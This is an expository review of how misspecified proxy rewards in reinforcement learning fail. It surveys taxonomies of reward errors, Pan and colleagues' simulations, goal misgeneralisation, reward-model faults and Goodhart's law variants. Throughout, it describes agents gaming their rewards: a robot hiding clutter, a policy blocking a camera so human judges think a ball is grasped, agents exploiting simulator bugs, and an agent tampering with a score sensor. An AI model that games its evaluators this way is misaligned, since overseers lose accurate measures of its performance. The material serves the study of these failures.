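# Failure modes of misspecified proxy rewards in reinforcement learning

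## Proxy reward, true reward and what counts as a failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and changes its behaviour to increase them. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The designers decide how to compute the reward. For many tasks they cannot compute exactly what they want, so they compute something close to it. This is often good enough, but sometimes the agent finds a way to earn high rewards that doesn't help the designers, and stronger training can make this more likely.

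### States, actions and returns

At each moment the environment is in some state, such as the positions of the pieces on a board or the locations of a robot and everything in its room. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, which in modern systems is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Training alters the policy. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that this is hard because the agent has no model of how its actions change the environment, so it has to learn their consequences by trial and error.

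A single reward is a poor guide, since a good move may pay off only later. Agents therefore aim at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 to the return. Chance affects both the environment and the policy, so one policy can produce many different returns. Policies are therefore compared by their average return, called the expected return and written J(π) for a policy π. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

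Real training often doesn't reach the best policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) takes "optimising" to mean running a search that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends to move towards higher reward, but may never reach the best one. Much of what follows depends on which policies the search reaches.

### Why designers settle for a proxy

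The true reward is the quantity the designers want maximised, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is the quantity the agent learns to maximise. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the gap with a robot that carries a mug. The designer wants the robot to move the mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking anything. The designer might write a formula that encourages the robot to keep some distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. This formula leaves out a good deal of what the designer wants, and the designer may discover the omissions only by watching the robot.

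Some goals cannot be measured directly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system meant to improve its users' well-being. Engineers cannot easily measure well-being, so they count clicks or hours watched. Other goals can be measured, but only with a lot of effort. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody can supply that judgement for every training example, so the designers use something easier to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

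Amodei and colleagues add a more technical reason for using a proxy. A robot perceives only part of the office, so it can never directly confirm that the office is clean. In principle, there is always a reward function over its actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective. But that function often involves complicated long-term dependencies that make it prohibitively hard to use, so designers reward the robot for how few messes it sees.

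According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the proxies for large language models come from human annotations, AI labels or programmatic verifiers. Developers often use the human and AI judgements to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how good an output is and uses that prediction as the reward. A programmatic verifier checks the output automatically, for example by running a unit test on code or comparing an answer with a known one. Researchers call the result a verifiable reward. In this report, "evaluator" means whatever computes the proxy, whether that is a formula, a reward model, a test suite or a person.

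Using a proxy is not necessarily a mistake. Image classifiers learn to make as few errors as possible on a fixed set of labelled pictures, which is a proxy for classifying any picture correctly. Rudner and Toner observe that machine learning has made much of its greatest progress on tasks where good-enough proxies like this one are easy to find.

A proxy is misspecified when it differs from the true reward in a way that changes which behaviour ranks higher. Doubling every reward does no harm, because the rankings stay the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise defines misspecification as a failure to preserve the true reward's ordering. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead defines it as the proxy greatly exceeding the true reward for some action in some state. That condition is easy to compute with, but ordering is the better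 test because the condition also includes harmless proxies. In a task of fixed length, for example, a proxy that adds a thousand points to the true reward at every step would meet the condition without changing the best policy.

### A robot that hides the clutter

Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot and suggest several ways it might go wrong, such as disabling its vision so that it finds no messes, or covering them with something it cannot see through. As a small numerical example, suppose the designers want a clean room and reward the robot for the absence of visible clutter. The robot can choose among four policies.

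| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Half clean | 5 | 5 |
| Clean | 8 | 8 |
| Hide the clutter | 10 | 2 |

Hiding the pile under a blanket earns the highest proxy score because it leaves no objects in view, whereas cleaning leaves a few. Its true score is 2, because the room at least looks tidier than before. Across the four policies, the correlation between proxy and true scores is about 0.50 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no linear relation), which many designers would accept. But training searches for the policy with the highest proxy score, so it favors hiding regardless of the true score.

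Now suppose that the training is weak. It starts from doing nothing, tries small changes, and reaches half cleaning and then cleaning. It never finds the policy of throwing a blanket over the mess, which requires an unusual sequence of movements. Proxy and true reward are identical for the three policies it reaches, so their correlation is exactly 1. The reward is as flawed as before, but anyone testing this robot would conclude that the reward was sound. A larger network or a longer training run could find the blanket policy.

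The two robots differ in what Pan and colleagues call optimisation power, the range of policies an agent can effectively search. This range depends on the size of the model, the length of training, and the precision of the agent's actions and observations. These are indirect measures of optimisation power, and Pan and colleagues caution that a larger model is not always more capable.

A real experiment produced a failure similar to the hiding robot's. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe a policy that human judges rewarded for grabbing a ball with a claw. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if the claw had grasped the ball, and the judges rewarded it.

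Behaviour that gains proxy reward without serving the true reward, or while harming it, is called reward hacking, reward gaming or specification gaming. Economists had already noticed the general pattern. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which became known as Goodhart's law. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement*, a profile of Goodhart, attributes the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

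### What more optimisation can do to the true reward

The fourth row could show a behaviour other than hiding. If the robot next learned to clean under the furniture as well, with scores of (10, 9), harder training would raise both rewards and the flaw in the proxy would never matter. If it instead learned to clean the room and then point the camera at a bare wall, with scores of (10, 8), the proxy reward would keep rising while the true reward levelled off. Hiding lowers the true reward, and training past the point where the true reward starts to fall is overoptimisation.

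Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified proxies across four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents of increasing power on each proxy, and for five of the nine, the true reward fell as power increased. In the Atari game, Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger models flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the game score rose along with the proxy. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything. These results show that a misspecified proxy doesn't always lower the true reward, but they don't estimate how often proxies fail in practice, because the researchers chose these proxies to be misspecified.

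In the same experiments, Pan and colleagues ran one policy thirty times for each of several agents and correlated the proxy and true returns across the runs. This differs from the correlation across policies in the robot's table, but an engineer could check it in practice. Reward hacking occurred even for some pairs of proxy and true rewards with a strongly positive correlation, though the most highly correlated pairs showed none and the negatively correlated pairs showed the most.

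The boundary of reward hacking is less settled than the definition suggests. The robot that cleans and then stares at a wall gains two points by useless behaviour but does no damage. A broad definition counts this as hacking. It is less clear that Skalse and colleagues would, since they reserve the term for cases where optimising the proxy leads to poor true performance. The meaning of "poor" is also unclear. Hiding the clutter scores 2, which is much worse than cleaning but better than having no robot. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a policy which falls short of the best possible true reward is not necessarily hacking, and finds little earlier work on where to draw the line. For the robot, the natural baseline is the score of 8 that a weaker search had already reached, and by that standard the extra training made the result worse.

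### Poor training and wrongly learned goals

An agent can do badly even when its reward is good. Amodei and colleagues count an objective as wrong if maximising it leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A robot stuck at half cleaning passes this test because its true score and proxy score are both only 5, and more training would improve both. The hiding robot fails because its training has already gone as well as it can.

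Poor training can also conceal a bad reward. Skalse and colleagues cite Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulation of a running creature. Better optimisation found a cartwheeling gait that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. Until then, nobody could have learned from the agents' behaviour that the environment allowed this gait.

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to keep separate from reward misspecification. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for an agent that remains competent in conditions unlike those of its training, but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its reward described. An agent that acted incompetently in the new conditions would show a failure of capability instead.

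Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left, must get past obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) explains that "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward on such levels. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin on the way.

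This differs from reward hacking in how the training reward would score the failing behaviour. Missing the coin earns nothing, whereas hiding the clutter earns 10. The remedies therefore differ. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure without changing the reward, by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. Varying the rooms in training would not help the cleaning robot, because hiding the clutter would be rewarded in every room.

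*My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, a forum post whose author admits to having hardly any machine learning experience, objects to this boundary because a single failure can have several causes. It suggests that CoinRun's levels were too uniform, that the learning algorithm may have settled too early on one strategy, and that the reward could have been higher for reaching the coin quickly. That last change would not have worked, because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, so the fastest way to reach it was also the fastest way right. But the general objection is fair, because designers choose both the training levels and the reward and are responsible for errors in either.

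Ngo and colleagues explain why the distinction is still worth making. Suppose an agent plans by predicting the results of its actions and rating them. Better predictions will correct its clumsy mistakes, but if it rates results by the wrong standard, they will also make it more effective at bringing about the wrong results.

### Four ways to sort the failures

Researchers could classify the robot that hides clutter in four ways. One approach looks for the error in the reward, and here the designers rewarded the absence of visible clutter when they wanted the absence of clutter. A statistical approach, based on four variants of Goodhart's law, examines how the proxy relates to the goal. Visible tidiness tracks real tidiness across ordinary behaviour but stops tracking it at the very top of the scale. A third approach identifies the part of the system the agent exploited, in this case the camera,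 and may suit an engineer who needs to fix the fault. The fourth examines what the trained system has learned, since a robot that hides clutter in one room is a smaller problem than one that, through training, tends to fool whatever checks its work.

These approaches lead to disagreement about whether a flawed reward must do harm, whether true performance declines gradually or suddenly as optimisation increases, and how often current AI agents exploit flawed scoring outside experiments designed to provoke it. The answer to the first question depends heavily on how rare unhackable proxies are. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if an increase in it can never lower the true reward. The most practical question is whether anyone who knows only the reward and the environment can tell, before training starts, which failure to expect.

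## The first view: sort failures by the error in the reward

The best argument for sorting failures by the error in the reward is that designers can read a reward function before training begins. A forgotten penalty is already missing when the formula is written, whereas nobody can be sure which part of a system an agent will exploit, or what habits it will pick up, until training is under way.

Finding such mistakes early would save a lot of work. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) describe the usual practice as trial and error: the designer writes a proxy, trains an agent on it, watches the result, edits the reward to remove the unwanted incentive, and trains again. They suspect that this eventually produces usable rewards but is slow and requires expertise in reinforcement learning that many experts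 in the task don't have. They also point out that the errors can be small, so correcting the reward for a few transitions (moves from one state to the next) may restore the best behaviour.

A designer who knows the exact error in a reward can sometimes prove how much harm it can do. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent in a small simulated cleaning task learns from the proxy reward alone and finds two ways to game it. The researchers then add a cost for these exploits and derive an exact identity relating the proxy reward, the true reward and the cost. If training strictly limits the cost, the identity guarantees a minimum level of true performance. However, the researchers chose the cost to target exploits the agent had already found, and a designer trying to spot such an error in advance would need some idea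 of what to look for.

### Weights, features and scope

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into three classes. They define them in words, but the differences are easier to see if the true reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, something the designers care about, such as commute time. Each w is a weight that sets how much its feature counts, and it is negative for things the designers want less of. Suppose a city wants short commutes and little acceleration, because hard acceleration increases carbon emissions.

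*Misweighting* keeps the features but changes their weights. The city might penalise acceleration too lightly, for example. An *ontological* error replaces a feature with another one meant to capture the same concept. A designer might measure congestion by average velocity instead of commute time. A *scope* error measures a feature over only part of its domain, such as some of the roads or some of the day. If the city monitors only its highways because sensors everywhere would cost too much, the agent can push the congestion onto local streets.

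A wrong weight often does no harm. Suppose one policy gives a 20-minute commute with 10 units of acceleration, and another gives 18 minutes with 16 units. If the true reward subtracts 1 point per minute and 0.5 points per unit of acceleration, the total penalties are 25 and 26, so the first policy is better. If the proxy subtracts only 0.4 points per unit of acceleration, the penalties are 24 and 24.4, and the first policy still ranks higher. The ranking reverses only when the weight on acceleration falls below a third.

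The flaw can still matter later, if stronger training finds a policy with, say, a 17-minute commute and 17 units of acceleration. At the faulty weight of 0.4, this policy's cost is 23.8, lower than that of either other policy, but its true cost is 25.5, higher than the gentle policy's 25.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan and colleagues sorted the nine flawed proxies from their four simulations, mentioned earlier, into these classes.

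The traffic simulator mixes cars that imitate human drivers with a few that the agent controls. In one road layout, cars join a highway from a ramp, and in another, four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The agent sees the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind them, and it sets the acceleration of each car it controls. The epidemic simulator uses data from Austin, Texas, and has five stages of social distancing. Each day the agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the stage.

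In the glucose simulator, the agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes it sees the last four hours of glucose readings and doses, then chooses the next dose. In Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river, sees only the pixels on the screen, and has eighteen possible actions.

| Setting | True reward | Flaw in the proxy | Class | Did true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
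| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too lightly | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | As above | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | As above | Uses velocity in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | As above | Measures velocity only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Balance of economic, health and political costs | Penalises health costs too lightly | Misweighting | No |
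| COVID | As above | Ignores political costs | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Penalises rough movement too lightly | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Game score | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | Ontological | No |
| Glucose | Low cost of treatment | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes, without a sudden change |

Pan and colleagues call the sudden cases phase transitions. At some threshold of capability, the agent's behaviour changes sharply, the proxy reward jumps and the true reward drops. Four of the five harmful proxies produced a phase transition. Ontological errors did harm in three of four cases and misweighting in one of four, but nine proxies, four of them for traffic, are too few to rank the classes of error.

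The researchers increased optimisation power mainly by using larger neural networks. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation. They also tried one other method in each of three simulations. In Riverraid, they trained for longer. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to a finer scale, which gave it more precise control. In the epidemic simulation, they tested more of the population, which gave the agent better information about the infection.

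More precise actions left the proxy reward roughly constant while the true reward fell. More testing had a similar but weaker effect. For an engineer who watches only the proxy, this is worse than a rising score, which would at least show that something had changed.

### What the stronger agents did

On the highway with a ramp, the proxy was average velocity and the true aim included short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The cars on the highway no longer had to slow down for them and greatly outnumbered them, so the average velocity rose. But the passengers on the ramp were stuck, so the average commute became much longer.

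Both averages can rise at once. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, it travels at 15 metres per second and the other ten at 18, for an average of 17.7. If it stops, the other ten travel at 20, for an average of 18.2. The average time to cover a kilometre is about 57 seconds if the car merges, and at least 73 seconds if it stops and has already waited five minutes. That time grows without limit as the car waits, but the stopped car can lower the average velocity only by a limited amount because its speed can't fall below zero.

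This may also explain why the change was sudden. A car that creeps onto the highway would slow everyone down and lower the average velocity, so behavior between merging and stopping earns little reward. Once a network learns that stopping earns more, training favors a complete switch.

The proxy for the epidemic agents covered health and the economy but ignored politics. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so its policy scored very well on the proxy. Pan and colleagues argue that the policy would be politically damaging, because strict rules without clear signs of infection may cause public unrest. How bad this failure is depends on how much weight one gives to political damage, and a public health official might well prefer the larger network's policy.

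In the glucose simulation, the agents minimised a medical measure of risk, while the true reward was the expected cost to a patient who couldn't easily afford treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced a hospital emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. The harm appeared without a phase transition, perhaps because an agent can increase a dose gradually.

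The survival proxy in Riverraid did no overall harm, although some agents froze the plane at the start of the level. A simulator bug made this possible, but freezing was worth learning only because the proxy rewarded survival. Someone who read the reward formula could have noticed that it rewarded an agent for doing nothing, but couldn't have known that the simulator would let a plane hang in the air.

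### Two warnings about apparently sound proxies

The correlations mentioned earlier suggest that agents also hack rewards that aren't obviously bad. Pan and colleagues measured them for two versions of each agent, one from the first 1% of training and one from the point where its proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower in the trained agents but still high, and the only negative one came from rewarding velocity instead of commute time on the merging road.

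These correlations compare runs of a single policy, so they can be high despite a serious flaw. For example, an epidemic policy might always impose early restrictions. The proxy and true rewards are both high when chance keeps infections low and both low when infections spread, so they are strongly correlated. But the political cost of early restrictions lowers the true reward by the same amount in every run, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

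The results also depend on how the researchers increased the agents' power. One Riverraid proxy penalises rough movement too lightly, and they mark it as harmless in their summary table. But when they trained an agent on this kind of proxy for longer, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. The table probably records the results for larger networks, which were their main test. If the longer training run counts too, six of the nine proxies did harm. An engineer who tested this reward only by enlarging the network could conclude that it was safe, then make the agent worse by training it for longer.

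### Rewarding a step towards the goal

Some mistakes fit poorly into the three classes. A designer may reward a state because it usually leads to something good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this conflating reward with value. The reward of a state is what it is worth in itself. Its value also includes the rewards that an agent can expect afterwards if it acts as well as possible, measured relative to the long-run average. They define a proxy r̂ as conflating the two when it satisfies

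c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

Here r is the true reward, V is the value, and the constants c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. At 0 the proxy would be the true reward, and at 1 it consists entirely of value.

Their example has three states: an ordinary state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large value M. The agent can stay in the ordinary state or on the stepping stone indefinitely. When it tries to leave the ordinary state, it reaches the stepping stone with a small probability ε. From there it can move to the goal, which sends it back to the ordinary state.

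Let M be 100 and ε be 1%. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns a true reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 5 for the stepping stone because the designer knows it leads to the goal. An agent that stays there forever earns 5 per step in proxy reward, whereas an agent that keeps visiting the goal earns about 1.03. Staying has a true reward of −1 per step, the worst any policy can do. With these numbers, any proxy reward above about 0.99 for the stepping stone makes staying earn more proxy reward than visiting the goal, even though the reward at the goal is a hundred times as large.

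Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this worst result once M is large enough and ε is small enough. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect trouble in any environment where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable states with low rewards are easy to revisit.

In an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) on the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to cross a ladder to reach a key and finish the level. The learned reward function rewarded it for reaching the top rung, so it stayed there indefinitely. Hand-designed rewards can have the same flaw. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly. Another agent, rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a destination, learned to circle the destination without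 ever arriving.

The designer gave the stepping stone a weight of 5 instead of −1 because it is useful. All this could be called misweighting, but that term leaves out the designer's reason. The stepping stone is in fact useful, so a colleague who checked whether useful states had high rewards would approve the formula. A better check is to ask whether a state would deserve its reward if nothing followed from it.

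Rewarding progress is not always wrong. Engineers do it deliberately because an agent rewarded only at the end may take far too long to learn, and Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method for adding such rewards without changing the ranking of policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace many cases of reward hacking to a related misjudgement, in which people underestimate how small rewards add up over a long run or wrongly predict which actions will earn the most.

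### Rewards learned from human judgements

When a network learns the reward from people's choices, designers have no formula to read, which weakens the main argument for this approach. They can still examine the data and the assumptions behind the training. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* divides the faults into three types. Roughly, model misspecification means that the training assumes the wrong relationship between people's choices and what they want, ambiguous preferences means that their choices don't show clearly what they want, and reward misgeneralisation means that the network judges new outputs badly.

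Marklund and colleagues examine a wrong assumption in a common training method, which treats a person's choice between two short pieces of behaviour as a comparison of the rewards within them. People also consider what will happen next. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may still choose them over ice cream to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way, and the comparisons are between single moves that together link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. Collecting more of the same data therefore wouldn't fix this complete conflation of reward and value.

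They illustrate the danger with an imaginary AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for progressively longer periods. A reward model that learned from transcripts of good therapy might reward each short success. The rewards stop when a cured patient leaves, so the policy with the highest reward could be to repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

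*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a different fault with a simple formula:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is the true probability that an output is acceptable, and s is a spurious feature that the people who supplied the data happened to favour. α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the reward matches the aim. Suppose the spurious feature is a confident tone and α is 0.8. A cautious answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 scores 0.74. A confident answer with q = 0.7 and s = 1 scores higher, at 0.76, although it is less likely to be acceptable. The paper also constructs a case in which training lowers the true rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

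This resembles misweighting, because a feature that should count for nothing has a positive weight, but nobody chose the weight and there may be nobody who knows the feature is there. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that the danger is greatest in outputs unlike the training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. A designer can't find these errors by reading anything, and has to search for strange outputs that score well.

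Even a designer who finds an error can't always tell whether it matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones, and shows that an error's category depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm as well as the reward. For instance, scoring mediocre outputs too low can speed up learning by steering the policy away from them. This seriously limits sorting by the error alone, since the same error could help one system and harm another.

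### The sources of reward hacking listed in 2016

Amodei and colleagues had earlier listed six sources of reward hacking, two of which correspond fairly well to Pan and colleagues' classes. Partially observed goals, such as cleaning an office that the robot can see only part of, tend to produce scope errors. Goodhart's law applies to proxies that match the goal only under ordinary conditions. A cleaning robot's success might normally be proportional to how much bleach it uses, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. This is an ontological error because the reward measures bleach use instead of cleanliness.

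Abstract rewards are a third source. If a concept is too abstract for a formula, a neural network may have to learn it, and learned reward models may give absurdly high scores to some unusual inputs. Feedback loops are harder to place. Suppose an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type and judges popularity by clicks. Larger type attracts more clicks, so a briefly popular ad can dominate permanently. Clicks may have been a reasonable measure until the system started changing the type size.

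The remaining two sources can cause failures even when the reward formula is correct. Complicated systems contain bugs, and the more strategies an agent has, the more likely one of them is to reach a bug that affects the reward. Environmental embedding means that a physical device, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward. An agent that plays a board game could therefore tamper with the sensor that counts the score, and checking the scoring rules would not reveal this.

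Amodei and colleagues discuss harmful side effects separately. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path, because a reward that leaves out the vase effectively gives it a weight of zero. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but there may be too many other breakable things to list. They conclude that bad rewards have general causes and shouldn't be treated simply as lapses by individual designers. If they are right, classifying the errors is useful, because the same few mistakes will recur in unrelated tasks. Their list also shows that designers need to check both the reward formula and the software and hardware that compute it.

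### Can one reward belong to several classes?

A fair objection is that the three classes overlap. Suppose the list of features includes both commute time and velocity. The true reward gives commute time a weight and velocity a weight of zero, and the proxy does the reverse. The ontological error can then be described as misweighting. So can an error of scope, if "velocity near the merge" and "velocity everywhere" are treated as two features. With a long enough list of features, every error of this kind can be described as a wrong weight.

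Some of Pan and colleagues' examples can fit more than one class. They label the epidemic proxy that ignores political costs as ontological, but ignoring a cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The proxy they label as a scope error measures velocity near the merge, while their table lists commute time as the aim, so it seems to change both the quantity measured and the area covered. If the labels are this flexible, the count of how often each class does harm partly depends on how the researchers chose to describe their rewards.

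The best reply is to count as features only what the designers' system already computes. An error is then misweighting if the designers can repair it by changing a number. It is ontological if they have to measure something else, and a scope error if they have to measure the same thing in more places or for longer. Changing a weight takes a minute, while monitoring every street in a city may take years. The epidemic proxy's label under this rule depends on whether the system already had a measure of political cost, but someone can check that by looking at the code.

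The reply works only if the designers know what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reuse the glucose simulation but reverse the roles. The patient's health is the true reward, and the proxy prioritizes saving money, so the agent sacrifices health to cut costs. The error is still ontological, because one quantity again replaces another. But the expensive, low-risk treatment that counted as the failure in Pan and colleagues' study is now close to what the designers want.

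## The second view: sort failures by how the proxy and the goal are related

Knowing what kind of error a reward contains often doesn't tell a designer what stronger training will do. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, misweighting and ontological errors were each harmful in some cases and harmless in others. Scott Garrabrant proposed looking at how the proxy and the goal vary together, and at how optimisation changes that relationship. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed his proposal into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart.

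The argument for sorting failures this way is that the relationship between the proxy and the goal determines whether more optimisation will help. If a proxy contains random noise, some of the effort is wasted, but harder training usually still improves performance on the goal. If a proxy is accurate only for ordinary behaviour, harder training can undo earlier gains.

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who can't act on the goal directly, so keeps only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. In reinforcement learning, the training process corresponds to the regulator, and a higher threshold means harder optimisation. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the four mechanisms with height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height helps, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is shorter (regressional).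 Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk (extremal). Practising basketball won't make anyone taller (causal). Aspiring players may lie about their height (adversarial).

### Random noise in the proxy

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. An option with a very high proxy score is probably good, but noise probably raised its score too, so its goal value tends to be lower than its score.

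Suppose the goal and the noise are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They contribute equally to the proxy, so on average each accounts for half of any score. A proxy score of 4 therefore implies an expected goal of 2, and a score of 6 implies 3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions. When both means are zero, it is

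expected goal = score × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise))

The fraction of the proxy score that reflects the goal stays the same as the score rises, so more optimisation always improves the goal on average. In reinforcement learning, this happens when a reward model relies on features that vary at random with respect to quality. But when Gao and colleagues trained language models against reward models, the true score eventually fell. They conclude that either the noise did not meet these assumptions or another mechanism caused the fall.

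Manheim and Garrabrant hold that regressional Goodhart can't be avoided, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of their own environment, calls it the easiest form to beat: "just use Bayes". The two claims are compatible because Bayes' rule corrects the estimate of the goal but doesn't remove the noise. The correction can still improve the choice of policy when some scores are noisier than others. For example, if the goal again has a standard normal distribution, a policy that scores 4 with a noise variance of 1 has an expected goal value of 2. A policy that scores 3 with a noise variance of 0.25 is the better choice, because its expected goal value is 2.4.

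### Proxies that hold only for ordinary behaviour

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches behaviour for which the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two cases.

An *insufficient model* fits ordinary behaviour well but is too simple. Suppose the proxy is x and the goal is x − x²/20. At x = 1 the goal is 0.95, so the two nearly agree. The goal peaks at 5 when x is 10, falls to zero when x is 20, and is −15 when x is 30. A designer who had seen only values of x below 2 might well have thought the proxy was very good.

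Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn that longer is better without limit. They had seen trained policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. They think extremal Goodhart was the main cause of the eventual fall in true scores.

In a *change of regime*, the designer may have learned the relationship between the proxy and the goal correctly, but a different relationship applies beyond some boundary. For instance, the goal might equal the proxy up to 10, and the proxy minus 8 above that. The goal then drops from 10 to 2 at the boundary and doesn't return to 10 until the proxy reaches 18. Pan and colleagues' highway example seems to fit this pattern, with the boundary where the agent starts parking its cars on the ramp.

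Careful measurement can help detect an insufficient model. In the first example, the goal is only 3.75 at x = 5, so the curve is already detectable there. But data from below the boundary can't reveal a change of regime, because the proxy fits them perfectly. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply. This reason applies more to a change of regime than to a smooth curve.

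### Changing the proxy without changing the goal

Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes to change the options, rather than selecting among existing ones, and the intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. This can happen even if the regulator understood the system correctly beforehand. For example, someone who builds many windmills according to an accurate map of wind speeds may slow the wind and make the map wrong.

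Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of intervention. In one, the regulator acts on a *shared cause* of the proxy and the goal. For example, scores on two school tests might be correlated because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains that skill in everyone, the remaining differences between pupils have other causes, and the two scores are less correlated. Similarly, programming skill raises both a coding model's unit-test results and the usefulness of its code. Once training has raised that skill as far as it can, further gains on the tests may come from something else. The proxy is then less useful, though the outcome isn't necessarily worse than before.

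The regulator may also act on an *intermediary* between the goal and the proxy. In Ngo and colleagues' ball-grasping example, the policy did this by changing the camera's picture without changing the grasp.

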